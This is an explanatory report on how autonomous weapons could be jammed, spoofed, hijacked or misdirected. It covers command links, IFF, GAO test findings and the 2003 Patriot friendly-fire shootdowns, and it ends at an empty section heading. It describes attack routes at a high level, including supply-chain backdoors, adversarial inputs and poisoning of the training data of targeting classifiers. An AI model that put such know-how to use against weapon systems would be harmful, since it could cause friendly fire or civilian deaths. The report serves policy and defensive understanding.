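# Autonomous weapons under cyberattack: friendly fire, recall and the choice to disconnect

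## What is an autonomous weapon, and what connects it to its operators?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Only some can take orders after launch, and both designs have risks. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use weapon that circles an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. It attacks radars and can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. Its operators need only a general idea of where the radars are. If friendly troops captured one of those radars an hour after launch and kept it running, it would emit the same signal and the Harpy would still attack it. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) warns that operators may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air, meaning order them to stop attacking. A radio channel would make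 recall possible, but the enemy could block it or use it to send its own orders.

American defence officials faced this choice with LOCAAS, a small munition meant to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from CNAS, the Washington think tank where Scharre also works, defence leaders thought the risk of attacking the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer flights. A data link could have addressed that risk, but it would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

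### Three kinds of control

Scharre sorts machines by what a person can do while the machine is working.

- In semi-autonomous operation the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval before continuing (a "human in the loop").
- In supervised autonomous operation the machine carries on by itself while a person watches, and it continues unless that person steps in to halt it ("on the loop").
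- In fully autonomous operation no person is able to watch the machine and correct it in time ("out of the loop").

Even a very simple device can be fully autonomous in this sense if nobody can intervene, because the classification doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that the loop phrases are not universally agreed legal classes.

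For weapons, the task that matters is choosing what to attack, and the semi-autonomous class is broader than the first definition suggests. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen, and nobody approves anything after it is fired. Scharre still calls it semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target and the missile has little freedom to find another. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such American weapons, follows the same logic. It allows the operator to choose a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank in general. A semi-autonomous weapon therefore differs from an autonomous one in that a person has already chosen its target, but it can be just as impossible to recall.

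Supervision, by contrast, depends on communication. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which runs fully autonomously while its owner is out. If the owner can monitor and adjust it from a phone, it is supervised for as long as the owner is watching. A weapon's equivalent of the phone is the command link, which is the radio, satellite or cable channel that carries orders to the weapon and reports back from it. When that channel fails or someone cuts it, the weapon is in a state engineers call lost link. A supervised weapon that keeps attacking in this state has become fully autonomous, even though its software has not changed.

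Designers can prevent this by building the weapon to stop. The Department of Defense requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area to either break off or get further input from its operator. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must break off.

A weapon that needs approval for each target, by contrast, cannot attack once it loses its link. Scharre describes a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that would send target data, perhaps with a picture, to a remote controller and wait for approval. Without a link, it would find radars but attack none of them. Most drones now at the front depend on their link even more. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a continuous link through which operators fly the machine, navigate, identify targets and fire. If the link is cut,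 most of these drones fall out of the sky or drift off course.

A working link does not guarantee supervision either, because a weapon may act before signals arrive or people notice that something is wrong. Scharre compares this to handing the steering wheel of a self-driving car to an inattentive passenger in dense motorway traffic, and calls it "merely the illusion of control."

### The five connections

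The command link gets most of the attention, but a weapon may have four other connections to the outside.

| Connection | What it carries | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Command link | Steering, target approvals and orders to stop; in return video, position and status | Orders to the weapon, reports back to the operator |
| Satellite navigation | Timing signals from which a receiver works out its position | To the weapon only |
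| Identification friend or foe (IFF) | A coded radio challenge and a coded reply, by which friendly forces recognise each other | Both ways, between the weapon or its launcher and other forces |
| Links to other weapons | Target data, positions and relayed signals | Both ways, among the weapons |
| Maintenance and update path | Software, maps, descriptions of targets, codes | Mostly into the weapon, before launch |

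Command links differ in what an enemy can do to them. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Russian troops also used Starlink satellite terminals without authorisation until SpaceX, the American company that runs the service, cut them off in February 2026. After that they relied more on mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. A mesh makes two rows of the table harder to tell apart, because a drone out of its operator's range can still receive orders through its neighbours. CNAS expected future weapons to also share target information and coordinate their strikes after launch.

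A military can sometimes tell friend from foe without a radio exchange with the weapon. Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, helps identify friendly forces and keep drones out of each other's way, so some of this work happens on networked computers far from the drone. At the other extreme, CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine from 1979, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one. Friendly crews stayed safe by knowing where the minefields were.

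The update path is the easiest to overlook because it is often closed during the attack. Every weapon that runs software has one, and modern forces want updates to be quick. The Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. The YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, has switched between two companies' autonomy software mid-flight. Its users can load new tactics as software updates without modifying the aircraft.

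"Disconnected" usually means only that the command link is off or never existed. A Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 was about as isolated as a weapon can be. Investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator, but they did find a small commercial computer made by Nvidia, according to Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, in the *New York Times*. The computer's contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code specifying which kinds of object to attack. Someone had loaded the images and code before launch, and anyone able to tamper with the computer at that stage could have changed what the drone did without sending it a signal. A less isolated weapon with its command link switched off might still receive satellite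 navigation signals, answer IFF challenges and exchange data with nearby weapons.

### Jamming, spoofing and intrusion

The Department of Defense lists cyberattack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys as separate things that can make a weapon fail, along with software errors and human mistakes. Press accounts often call several of these kinds of interference "hacking".

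Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the weapon, or its operator, cannot receive it. The attacker gains no control over the weapon. Depending on the instructions already stored in it, the weapon may then crash, turn back, or keep attacking with nobody able to call it off.

Spoofing means sending false signals or data that the weapon processes as real. A false satellite signal can make a receiver calculate the wrong position, and the weapon's software will then steer to the wrong place, even though the software has not been altered and is working as designed.

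Intrusion gives an attacker access to a weapon's software. Scharre cites two hackers who showed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. An intruder with comparable access to a weapon could hijack it, choosing where it goes or what it attacks. While jamming has no effect once the jammer is off, altered code can remain after the intruder's connection ends, until someone finds and replaces it.

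Scharre also describes behavioural hacking, an attack that needs no connection to the weapon. The enemy exploits the weapon's predictable reactions to trick it into acting as the enemy wants. Cutting the weapon's links does not prevent this, because the weapon must still observe the world to find targets.

Militaries fear an "unintended engagement", whatever its cause. The Department of Defense applies the term when a US military operation uses force on people or things that its commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term covers friendly fire, which is an attack on one's own or allied forces, and unintended attacks on civilians. It also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department's 2012 wording, which Scharre reproduces, covered only force that resulted in damage. The current wording has no such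 condition, so a missile that narrowly misses a friendly convoy now counts as well.

The definition depends on what commanders and operators intended, and it does not require a fault in the weapon. The Harpy diving into a captured radar would be an unintended engagement even if every part of it worked correctly. An attack by a hijacked weapon would also count, even though the hijacker intended it.

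### How much autonomy weapons have now

Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", though he classed one existing weapon, the Harpy, as fully autonomous. The US Navy had fielded other exceptions decades earlier, including CAPTOR and, in the early 1980s, a Tomahawk anti-ship missile that searched for its target by radar if the ship had moved. The missile was never used in combat and is no longer in service. Two supervised systems from the same decade are better known: the Army's Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Aegis, which protects ships. Both have an automatic mode for air raids too large for human operators to handle. They can also revert quickly to human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

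The war in Ukraine has since made a narrower form of autonomy routine. An operator finds and designates a target, and the drone's software takes over for the last seconds, staying locked on after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone that hit what was probably a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing contact with its operator. These weapons are semi-autonomous, since a person picked the target, but the operator cannot recall them in those final seconds.

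Both Ukraine and Russia have used drones designed to find and attack targets without an operator. In 2024 about ten Ukrainian drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a mode in which software searched for targets and struck them, according to iDNES.cz's *AI drony samy určí, kdo zemře*, a Czech news report. The main Russian example is the V2U, which is configured to select and attack targets on its own after launch. Ukrainian analysts found that V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer carried the external communications equipment that would suggest operator control. Semafor's short item *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (June 2026) reported that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. In a drone of that type, losing the link causes the software to take over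 the choice of target.

How far this amounts to full autonomy depends on the definition. CSIS uses a strict one, which requires a system to receive only a goal and then plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find the target and decide how to strike. By that standard, CSIS concluded in 2026, "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", with the V2U coming closest. Yet the same paper states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements are compatible only if the second uses the looser definition that most governments and lawyers use, the ability to select and attack a target without further human intervention.

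Even by the lower standard, it is debatable whether the drone that killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia strike was an autonomous weapon. Operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, and its software picked the object to hit, most likely propane tanks. Kramer's report treats this as fully autonomous targeting. Salon calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, because people had chosen the target area and left only the final aim point to the machine. Under the American definition, the drone looks semi-autonomous if the petrol station was the target, but it was an autonomous weapon if the station was only the place to search. The technical evidence does not settle which it was. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was its product, but the account of what the code did comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. However the drone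 is classified, the missing antennas show that nobody could have called it off after launch.

Salon found no reliable count of such weapons, though reports suggest that drones with AI functions for finding targets or guiding themselves make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and added that a human decides whether to use the guidance. A typical strike is still labour-intensive. CSIS counts three to six people behind one small piloted drone that hits its target, including a pilot on the command link and a commander who decides whether to attack.

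## How can an attacker take over or misdirect an autonomous weapon?

A cyberattack on a weapon can have three results. Denial stops the weapon from working or from receiving its operator's commands. Misdirection sends it to the wrong place or makes it attack the wrong target, but gives the attacker no further control over it. Hijacking lets the attacker control the weapon. Which of these an attacker can achieve depends on what they can access, and whether they can access it before launch or only while the weapon is in the air.

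| Route | What the attacker must have | When | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False orders on the command link | A signal that the weapon accepts as its operator's, or control of the operator's terminal | In flight | Up to full control |
| False navigation signals | A transmitter that the weapon's receiver can pick up | In flight | Misdirection |
| Malicious code | Access to a part, an update or maintenance equipment | Mostly before launch | Anything from a crash to full control |
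| Deceptive inputs to sensors and image classifiers | A way to alter what the weapon observes, and some knowledge of its software | In flight | Misdirection or a missed target |
| Tampered training data | Access to the data from which the software learns | Long before launch | Errors that the attacker chose in advance |
| Behavioural hacking | Knowledge of how the weapon reacts | In flight | Misdirection or wasted weapons |

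Researchers and military testers have shown that some of these attacks work, but mostly on cars, road signs and weapons still in development. Claims that the other attacks would work rest largely on argument.

### False orders on the command link

To give orders to a weapon in flight, an attacker must get a signal to its receiver and make the weapon treat that signal as its operator's. Designers can make this very difficult by having the weapon reject any order without a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. They can also encrypt the traffic so that an eavesdropper learns little about what a valid order looks like.

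Neither measure stops jamming, which needs only enough power on the right frequencies and can drown out messages the jammer's crew cannot read. A hijacker has to know the format of the orders, produce the right code for each one, and understand what each order makes that model of weapon do. The real operator may still be transmitting, and may notice that the weapon has stopped following orders. An attacker who fails at any of these steps is left with a weapon that does not respond to them or, at best, one that has stopped working. Jamming could have achieved that with far less preparation, which is why it is a much more common threat.

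An attacker may be able to avoid the codes by breaking into the computer that sends the orders. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how a Pentagon test team took over the operators' terminals of a weapon under development. The testers could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. GAO did not report that they sent a false order to a weapon in flight. But if a terminal attaches the secret codes automatically, an intruder's orders from that terminal will look genuine.

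A human crew might still refuse such an order. In Scharre's example, soldiers who receive a radio message telling them to attack friendly forces could easily dismiss it as a clumsy enemy trick. If they were given target coordinates that turned out to be their own base, they might assume it was a mistake. An autonomous weapon cannot make that judgement unless a programmer has foreseen the case and written a rule for it.

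GAO reported in 1996 that attackers had taken control of entire defence computer systems, many of which supported critical functions such as weapons. The report was about these supporting computers and is not evidence that anyone had hijacked a weapon in flight.

### False navigation signals

If a weapon steers by satellite navigation, an attacker can try to misdirect it by imitating the satellite signal. This requires no access to the weapon's software and no knowledge of its orders. However, the attacker must be close enough or powerful enough during the flight for the receiver to pick up the false signal instead of the real one. A receiver that can check whether a signal is authentic is much harder to deceive.

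The false signal usually only misdirects the weapon, because it does not change the weapon's orders or list of targets. To bring the weapon down at a chosen place, the attacker would also have to know its true position and intended route, and keep the deception consistent throughout. Defenders who only want to protect a city can push an attack drone off course without knowing where it will go, and it may end up among people who belong to neither side of the war. An autonomous drone that searches for targets on arrival will then search the wrong area.

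GAO warned in 2018 that weapons depend on outside systems for positioning and navigation. A successful attack on one of those systems could keep a weapon from completing its mission, or even cause physical damage and loss of life. A second means of navigation reduces this dependence. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had stored terrain images to navigate by, so a false satellite signal would not necessarily have misled it.

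### Malicious code from suppliers, maintenance or updates

Code planted inside a weapon can do more than a false signal, since it may alter any function that the software controls. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), identified suppliers as one way in. Private companies develop much of the technology for autonomy, and militaries often adopt civilian parts that were not designed to military security standards, then add protection afterwards. Someone at a supplier could deliberately insert a backdoor, a hidden means of entry, or a programmer could accidentally leave an error that is just as useful to an attacker.

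The attacker needs access before launch, sometimes years before, but the effect may come much later. Vignard describes malicious code that sits in a weapon until something triggers it, with no advance warning. If the weapon has a working communications link, the attacker may be able to send the trigger, or even new instructions, which would amount to hijacking the weapon. Without a link, the code needs a built-in trigger, such as a date or a place, and the attacker must decide beforehand what the code will do.

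The malicious software Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control. Many weapons, like that facility, contain industrial control systems, the type of computer that opens valves and regulates engines. A warship may use them to run its engines and put out fires. Defence officials told GAO that the offices in charge of weapon programmes may not know which of these systems their weapons contain.

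A weapon can be hacked even if it is kept off the internet. GAO pointed out that an attacker could reach an isolated system through USB devices, compact discs, or radio and radar receivers. An attacker can also use a minor component to reach an important one. In 2015, for example, hackers took over a Jeep remotely by entering through an internet-connected part and moving from there to the internal network that joins its control units. Officials from several weapon programmes nevertheless felt that their weapons were safer than other computer systems, and noted that weapons typically had no direct internet connection.

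An attacker who controls the path for software updates can install malicious code on every weapon that receives them. But a weapon that goes without updates keeps its known flaws, and attackers may know them too, because a company that publishes a fix for commercial software also reveals where the flaw was. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Testing matters because a faulty fix that would only inconvenience email users could be catastrophic in a missile. Some deployed weapons can receive fixes only when they return to particular locations.

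### What testers found in American weapons

For a 2018 audit, GAO reviewed the reports of tests that the Department of Defense ran on its weapons between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that an enemy could use to compromise the weapon's mission. Test teams used relatively simple tools to get into the weapons' systems and take full or partial control.

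A team of two testers needed one hour to get into one system and one day to control all of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In several cases the programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so testers looked it up online. One system limited what each user could do but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. Even looking for weaknesses could do damage, and testers had to stop one test for safety reasons after only scanning the system.

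Operators often failed to notice the testers. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no effort to hide. When testers rebooted one system, its operators did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red and users had stopped paying attention to it.

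This is a particular problem for a supervised autonomous weapon, whose safety depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. Vignard points out that machine learning makes this harder, because learning systems sometimes make choices that look strange but turn out to be good, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Operators who get used to such choices are less able to recognise strange behaviour as a possible sign of an intrusion.

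Programme offices already knew about some of the flaws. In one case they had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. The officials said they had worked out a solution but blamed a contractor's error for the failure to put it in place.

The audit covers major weapons in general, not autonomous weapons in particular, and the tests took place while programmes could still correct flaws before fielding. The results therefore don't show that an enemy could seize any American weapon within a day. Some officials complained that testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and National Security Agency officials rejected the complaint, saying that an enemy faces no comparable limits on time and money and that the extra help let testers imitate a more capable attacker.

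An attack's success also depends on the type of access the attacker has. One weapon kept out remote attackers but not insiders, who have a login and physical access, or unauthorised people with physical access, such as a visitor touring a warship. Neither group can reach a weapon in flight, so their success is better evidence of what could happen in a hangar or a port than of hijacking by radio.

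In other respects the tests probably understated the danger. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system, while an enemy could spend months or years. Testers looked for the easiest way in and did not try to list every flaw. They mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. They generally did not test industrial control systems, and the tests that GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. One weapon used its manufacturer's corporate network, which the test team was not allowed to attack. GAO concluded that the Department of Defense did not know the full extent of its weapons' flaws.

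### Deceptive inputs to sensors and image classifiers

An attacker can also change what the weapon's sensors detect instead of changing its software. Many targeting programs use an image classifier, usually a neural network trained on examples to sort pictures into categories such as "truck" or "tank". An adversarial input is a picture or object altered so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. Attackers generally try to keep the alteration small enough that a person would notice nothing unusual.

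In an April 2026 policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that argues for AI legislation, gives a well-known example. Researchers stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign in specific patterns, and an image-recognition system confidently identified it as a speed limit sign. ARI also cites systems that misidentified objects after changes to individual pixels. Anyone who can reach a road sign can put tape on it, but changing pixels requires access to the data between the camera and the classifier. An intruder with that access to a weapon may be able to do worse things than alter its images.

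The military equivalent of the tape might be a painted pattern or a panel on a vehicle. An attacker would have to put it in place before the weapon arrived and would need to know a good deal about the classifier. The attacker could at most make the weapon overlook a target or attack the wrong one, and could not steer it afterwards.

ARI's examples do not come from attacks on weapons. A pattern that works on a road sign might fail on a moving vehicle that a drone sees from above, through smoke or with a thermal camera. But as ARI points out, the attacker in war may be a foreign intelligence service with the resources to find out how a system fails and then cause that failure. Wreckage would help it do this, especially if the software is unencrypted, as it was in the Zaporizhzhia drone. Someone with a copy of a classifier can test alterations on it as often as they like.

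Older air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis follow rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can trace why an input produced a given response. A trained network has no such list of rules, which makes it harder to predict which inputs will fool it. ARI therefore wants people to stay involved, since they can recognise tricks that software misses. But the same paper argues that supervisors who are short of time tend to approve whatever the machine proposes. A supervisor who would recognise the taped sign as a stop sign in a photograph will probably accept the software's label if they see only the label and have a few seconds to decide.

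### Tampered training data

Data poisoning is the same kind of deception carried out much earlier. The attacker alters the examples a targeting program learns from so that it consistently makes a particular mistake. In ARI's example, the program learns to identify civilian vehicles as military targets, or the reverse. The attacker needs access to the data before training but never needs access to the weapon.

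According to ARI, neither the operator nor the program can detect the corruption while the weapon is operating, because the program is doing what it learned to do. ARI also says it is unclear whether current methods of checking where data came from are good enough for critical military uses. Vignard said in 2017 that engineers could not trace why a neural network had produced a given output or verify that it would always perform as required. A test may therefore miss a planted error unless it includes the kind of picture that triggers it.

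This early access makes the attack less precise, because the attacker must choose the mistake long before knowing where the weapon will fight or what it will encounter, and cannot correct it later. Ordinary testing will reveal the mistake if it is too common, and it may never occur in combat if it is too rare. ARI relies on other people's research here and describes no case in which anyone poisoned the data of a fielded weapon, so this route remains hypothetical for weapons.

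Project Maven, the American military's program for finding objects in drone and satellite images, shows how much depends on training data even when nobody has tampered with it. Its software originally learned from pictures of the Middle East. When the Americans tried to use it to monitor refugee movements in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Armies that need new data quickly during a war have less time to check it, which gives an attacker a better chance of poisoning it.

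An attacker could also misdirect a weapon without touching it, through a system such as Maven, which finds possible targets and leaves people to decide what to do about them. Vignard warns that attackers could manipulate such decision aids by the same methods as weapons. A person could then choose the wrong target in good faith and assign it to a semi-autonomous weapon that is working correctly.

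### Behavioural hacking

Behavioural hacking, which exploits a weapon's predictable reactions, needs the least access. For example, an enemy could try to use a decoy transmitter to draw a Harpy away from the real radar.

Scharre takes a possible real case from the stock market, and it shows how hard such an attack can be to prove. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. American regulators first attributed this "flash crash" to an automated sale that took 20 minutes instead of several hours, and to the way high-speed trading programs responded to it. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using his own trading algorithms to manipulate the market. A senior official at a financial regulator said the trader's conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Outside researchers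 pointed to a combination of causes, and Scharre says only that behavioural hacking may have been a factor.

Fully autonomous weapons would interact with enemy systems at high speed, with neither side knowing the other's software. Vignard suggests that someone could deliberately set off a military equivalent of the flash crash, in which opposing systems escalate before people can step in. That scenario is speculative. Stock exchanges can automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that no outside authority can call a halt in war.

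Weapons are hard to protect against behavioural hacking because the predictability that attackers exploit also makes a weapon safer to use. Commanders want to know what a weapon will do before they launch it, and a weapon that varied its reactions to confuse the enemy would be harder for its own side to test and trust. Keeping the weapon's reactions secret is more practical, but this becomes harder with every attack the enemy observes and every wreck they recover.

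### More recent audits

When GAO published its findings in 2018, the Department of Defense had issued or updated at least 15 policies and guidance documents on weapon cybersecurity since 2014. It had also begun to require that new weapons keep their critical functions during a cyberattack. GAO thought it was too early to say whether the weapons had become more secure.

GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, counts how many programmes carried out security assessments on time, not how many flaws the assessments found. Fewer major programmes than a year earlier had completed key assessments before the development milestones they were meant to inform. Among programmes on a fast track intended to finish within five years, only four of 19 had completed them, or planned to, before moving to their next stage, compared with three of 12 the year before.

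Some programmes plan to run the tests later. The Air Force, for instance, intends to carry out two key security tests of the B-52 bomber's new radar after production has started. GAO counts any testing as a positive step, but a flaw found late is harder to fix because less time and money remain.

Most programmes also lacked a strategy for "zero trust", a set of principles under which a system verifies every access attempt, including those from inside its own network. One reason they gave was that the weapon had no network connection. GAO had warned against this kind of confidence eight years earlier. The department has written zero-trust guidance for the operational technology that supports weapons and says separate guidance for weapons will follow.

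Pentagon testers may also have trouble imitating a modern attacker. In *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, Bertuca (2025) described the annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees weapons testing and reports to Congress. He reported that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to test major weapons against threats that included AI, cyberattack and electronic warfare. The office has since lost staff, and GAO found in June 2026 that the cuts had limited its ability to oversee tests, according to a summary by Legis1. Legis1 also reports that the office had 173 programmes on its 2025 oversight list.

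This work is now harder for outsiders to follow. The test office removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to the watchdog group POGO, which has put copies online and thinks the removal appears to violate federal law.

### What AI changes in the search for flaws

Most of the break-ins in GAO's audit relied on simple mistakes such as default passwords. An attacker who finds no such mistake has to find a flaw in the software, which has traditionally taken skilled people a long time. Vignard describes programs that can now do part of this work, automatically finding bugs and writing code to exploit them. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines had to find and repair flaws within seconds instead of the usual months, while also looking for weaknesses in their opponents' software. The Department of Defense later hired the team behind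 the winning machine, Mayhem, to look for flaws in programs that the US military uses.

That contract shows that defenders can use the same tools. Faster searches could ease the shortage of time that limited the tests GAO reviewed. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly flaws can be repaired. An office computer may get a fix overnight, but a weapon may have to wait months for tests and then longer until it returns to base. In the meantime, an attacker with a fast search tool may find the same flaw.

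Even without such tools, flaws could stay open for a long time. DARPA noted in 2016 that the Heartbleed bug had existed in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it, and cited an estimate that the average flaw lasted ten months before somebody found and fixed it. Governments sometimes keep the flaws they find secret for their own use. Hackers stole EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting one such flaw, from a government agency and leaked it, and it became part of the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. If automated searches produce more of these exploits, governments will hold more of them that can be stolen.

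Hijacking a weapon is harder than winning a contest between computers or using an AI system to break into a simulated network. A simulated network may have no radio link, secret keys or specialised missile parts, and it gives the AI system something to attack from the start. An attacker who wants to search a weapon for flaws must first get its software from a supplier, a maintenance computer or a wreck. If the software in the wreck is unencrypted, the search can begin at once.

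## How could a compromised weapon attack its own side, and how far could the damage spread?

An attacker who hijacks a weapon can direct it at the forces that launched it, but an attacker can also cause friendly fire with less control. Militaries rely on a few safeguards to stop weapons from targeting their own forces. If an attacker breaks one of these safeguards, the weapon may attack friendly forces while otherwise working as designed.

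### How a weapon tells friend from enemy

In an identification friend or foe (IFF) exchange, a radio unit on the friendly aircraft, called a transponder, automatically answers a coded challenge. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes five IFF modes, which can work together or alone. All coalition aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq used Mode 1, whose code is unencrypted, unlike Mode 4's.

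A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. An attacker can therefore make a friendly aircraft look suspicious without breaking the encryption, by jamming the exchange, disabling the transponder or deleting the codes from the launcher. An attacker would need the secret code to forge a correct Mode 4 reply, and the forgery would only protect an enemy aircraft.

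Forces can also share data on where their own units are. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically draws a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. An intruder who deleted an aircraft from this data, or shifted its position, would leave it unprotected. Delaying the data could have the same effect if the aircraft is moving fast. A person still checks every C-RAM target before the system fires.

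Commanders can also confine a weapon to an area that contains no friendly forces, and give their own aircraft fixed routes, heights and speeds. The weapon then does not need to recognise friendly forces, but it does need an accurate position and the right boundaries. An intruder could alter the stored boundaries, or a false satellite signal could lead the weapon outside the correct ones.

Target recognition software adds an object to the target list when what the sensors detect matches a stored description, such as a radar's signal or a missile's speed and angle of descent. An attacker might be able to put friendly forces on the list without adding them by name, just by broadening the description of an enemy target so that more objects match it.

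If a weapon may attack anything not identified as friendly, an attacker only has to block that identification to turn the weapon on its own side. If the weapon must also recognise the object as an enemy, the attacker needs to cause a false match as well. The American Patriot air defence system used both kinds of evidence in 2003. It identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal.

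### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

At 2.48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its radar screen that indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

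American investigators concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry therefore had to explain how a crew following the rules had killed two allies.

IFF had failed in both the battery and the aircraft. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not respond. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any challenge during the whole mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The crew could use the procedures for flying with broken IFF only if they knew it was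 broken.

The battery's computer then misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and an aircraft coming in to land met them. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the misclassification.

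The battery also lacked information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Ministry of Defence calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was cut off from its headquarters. A person still approved the shot, so the Patriot was semi-autonomous.

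Scharre quotes a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which found that IFF had "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already exposed the problem. A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The F-16's pilot destroyed the radar without killing anyone.

Patriot units then kept their systems on standby so that they could not fire automatically. But on April 2 a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). According to Scharre, the battery's computer had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system from standby to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in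 an automatic firing mode and would fire once it was switched. Investigators never established why the Patriot missile hit the F/A-18. Its seeker may have locked onto the aircraft because it was nearby.

Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, writes instead that the Patriot misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and recommended it as a target, and that the operator approved the shot despite having information that it was not a missile. This would make the battery a semi-autonomous weapon whose operator trusted it too much. In Scharre's version, it was a supervised autonomous weapon whose supervisor did not understand what mode it was in. The difference matters because requiring a person's approval would have added a safeguard in Scharre's version, but in Lewis's version approval was already required and did not prevent the shot.

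Scharre credits operators with keeping the shootdowns from becoming much worse, because they quickly regained control and halted the system once they realised it was malfunctioning. The supervised autonomous weapons in service when he wrote were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where operators had wired controls and could physically disable a weapon. Operators would have neither option with a drone hundreds of miles away. Even with people on the spot, the halt after the Tornado shootdown was only partly effective, because one operator's mistake made a battery fire again.

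### Why rare mistakes added up

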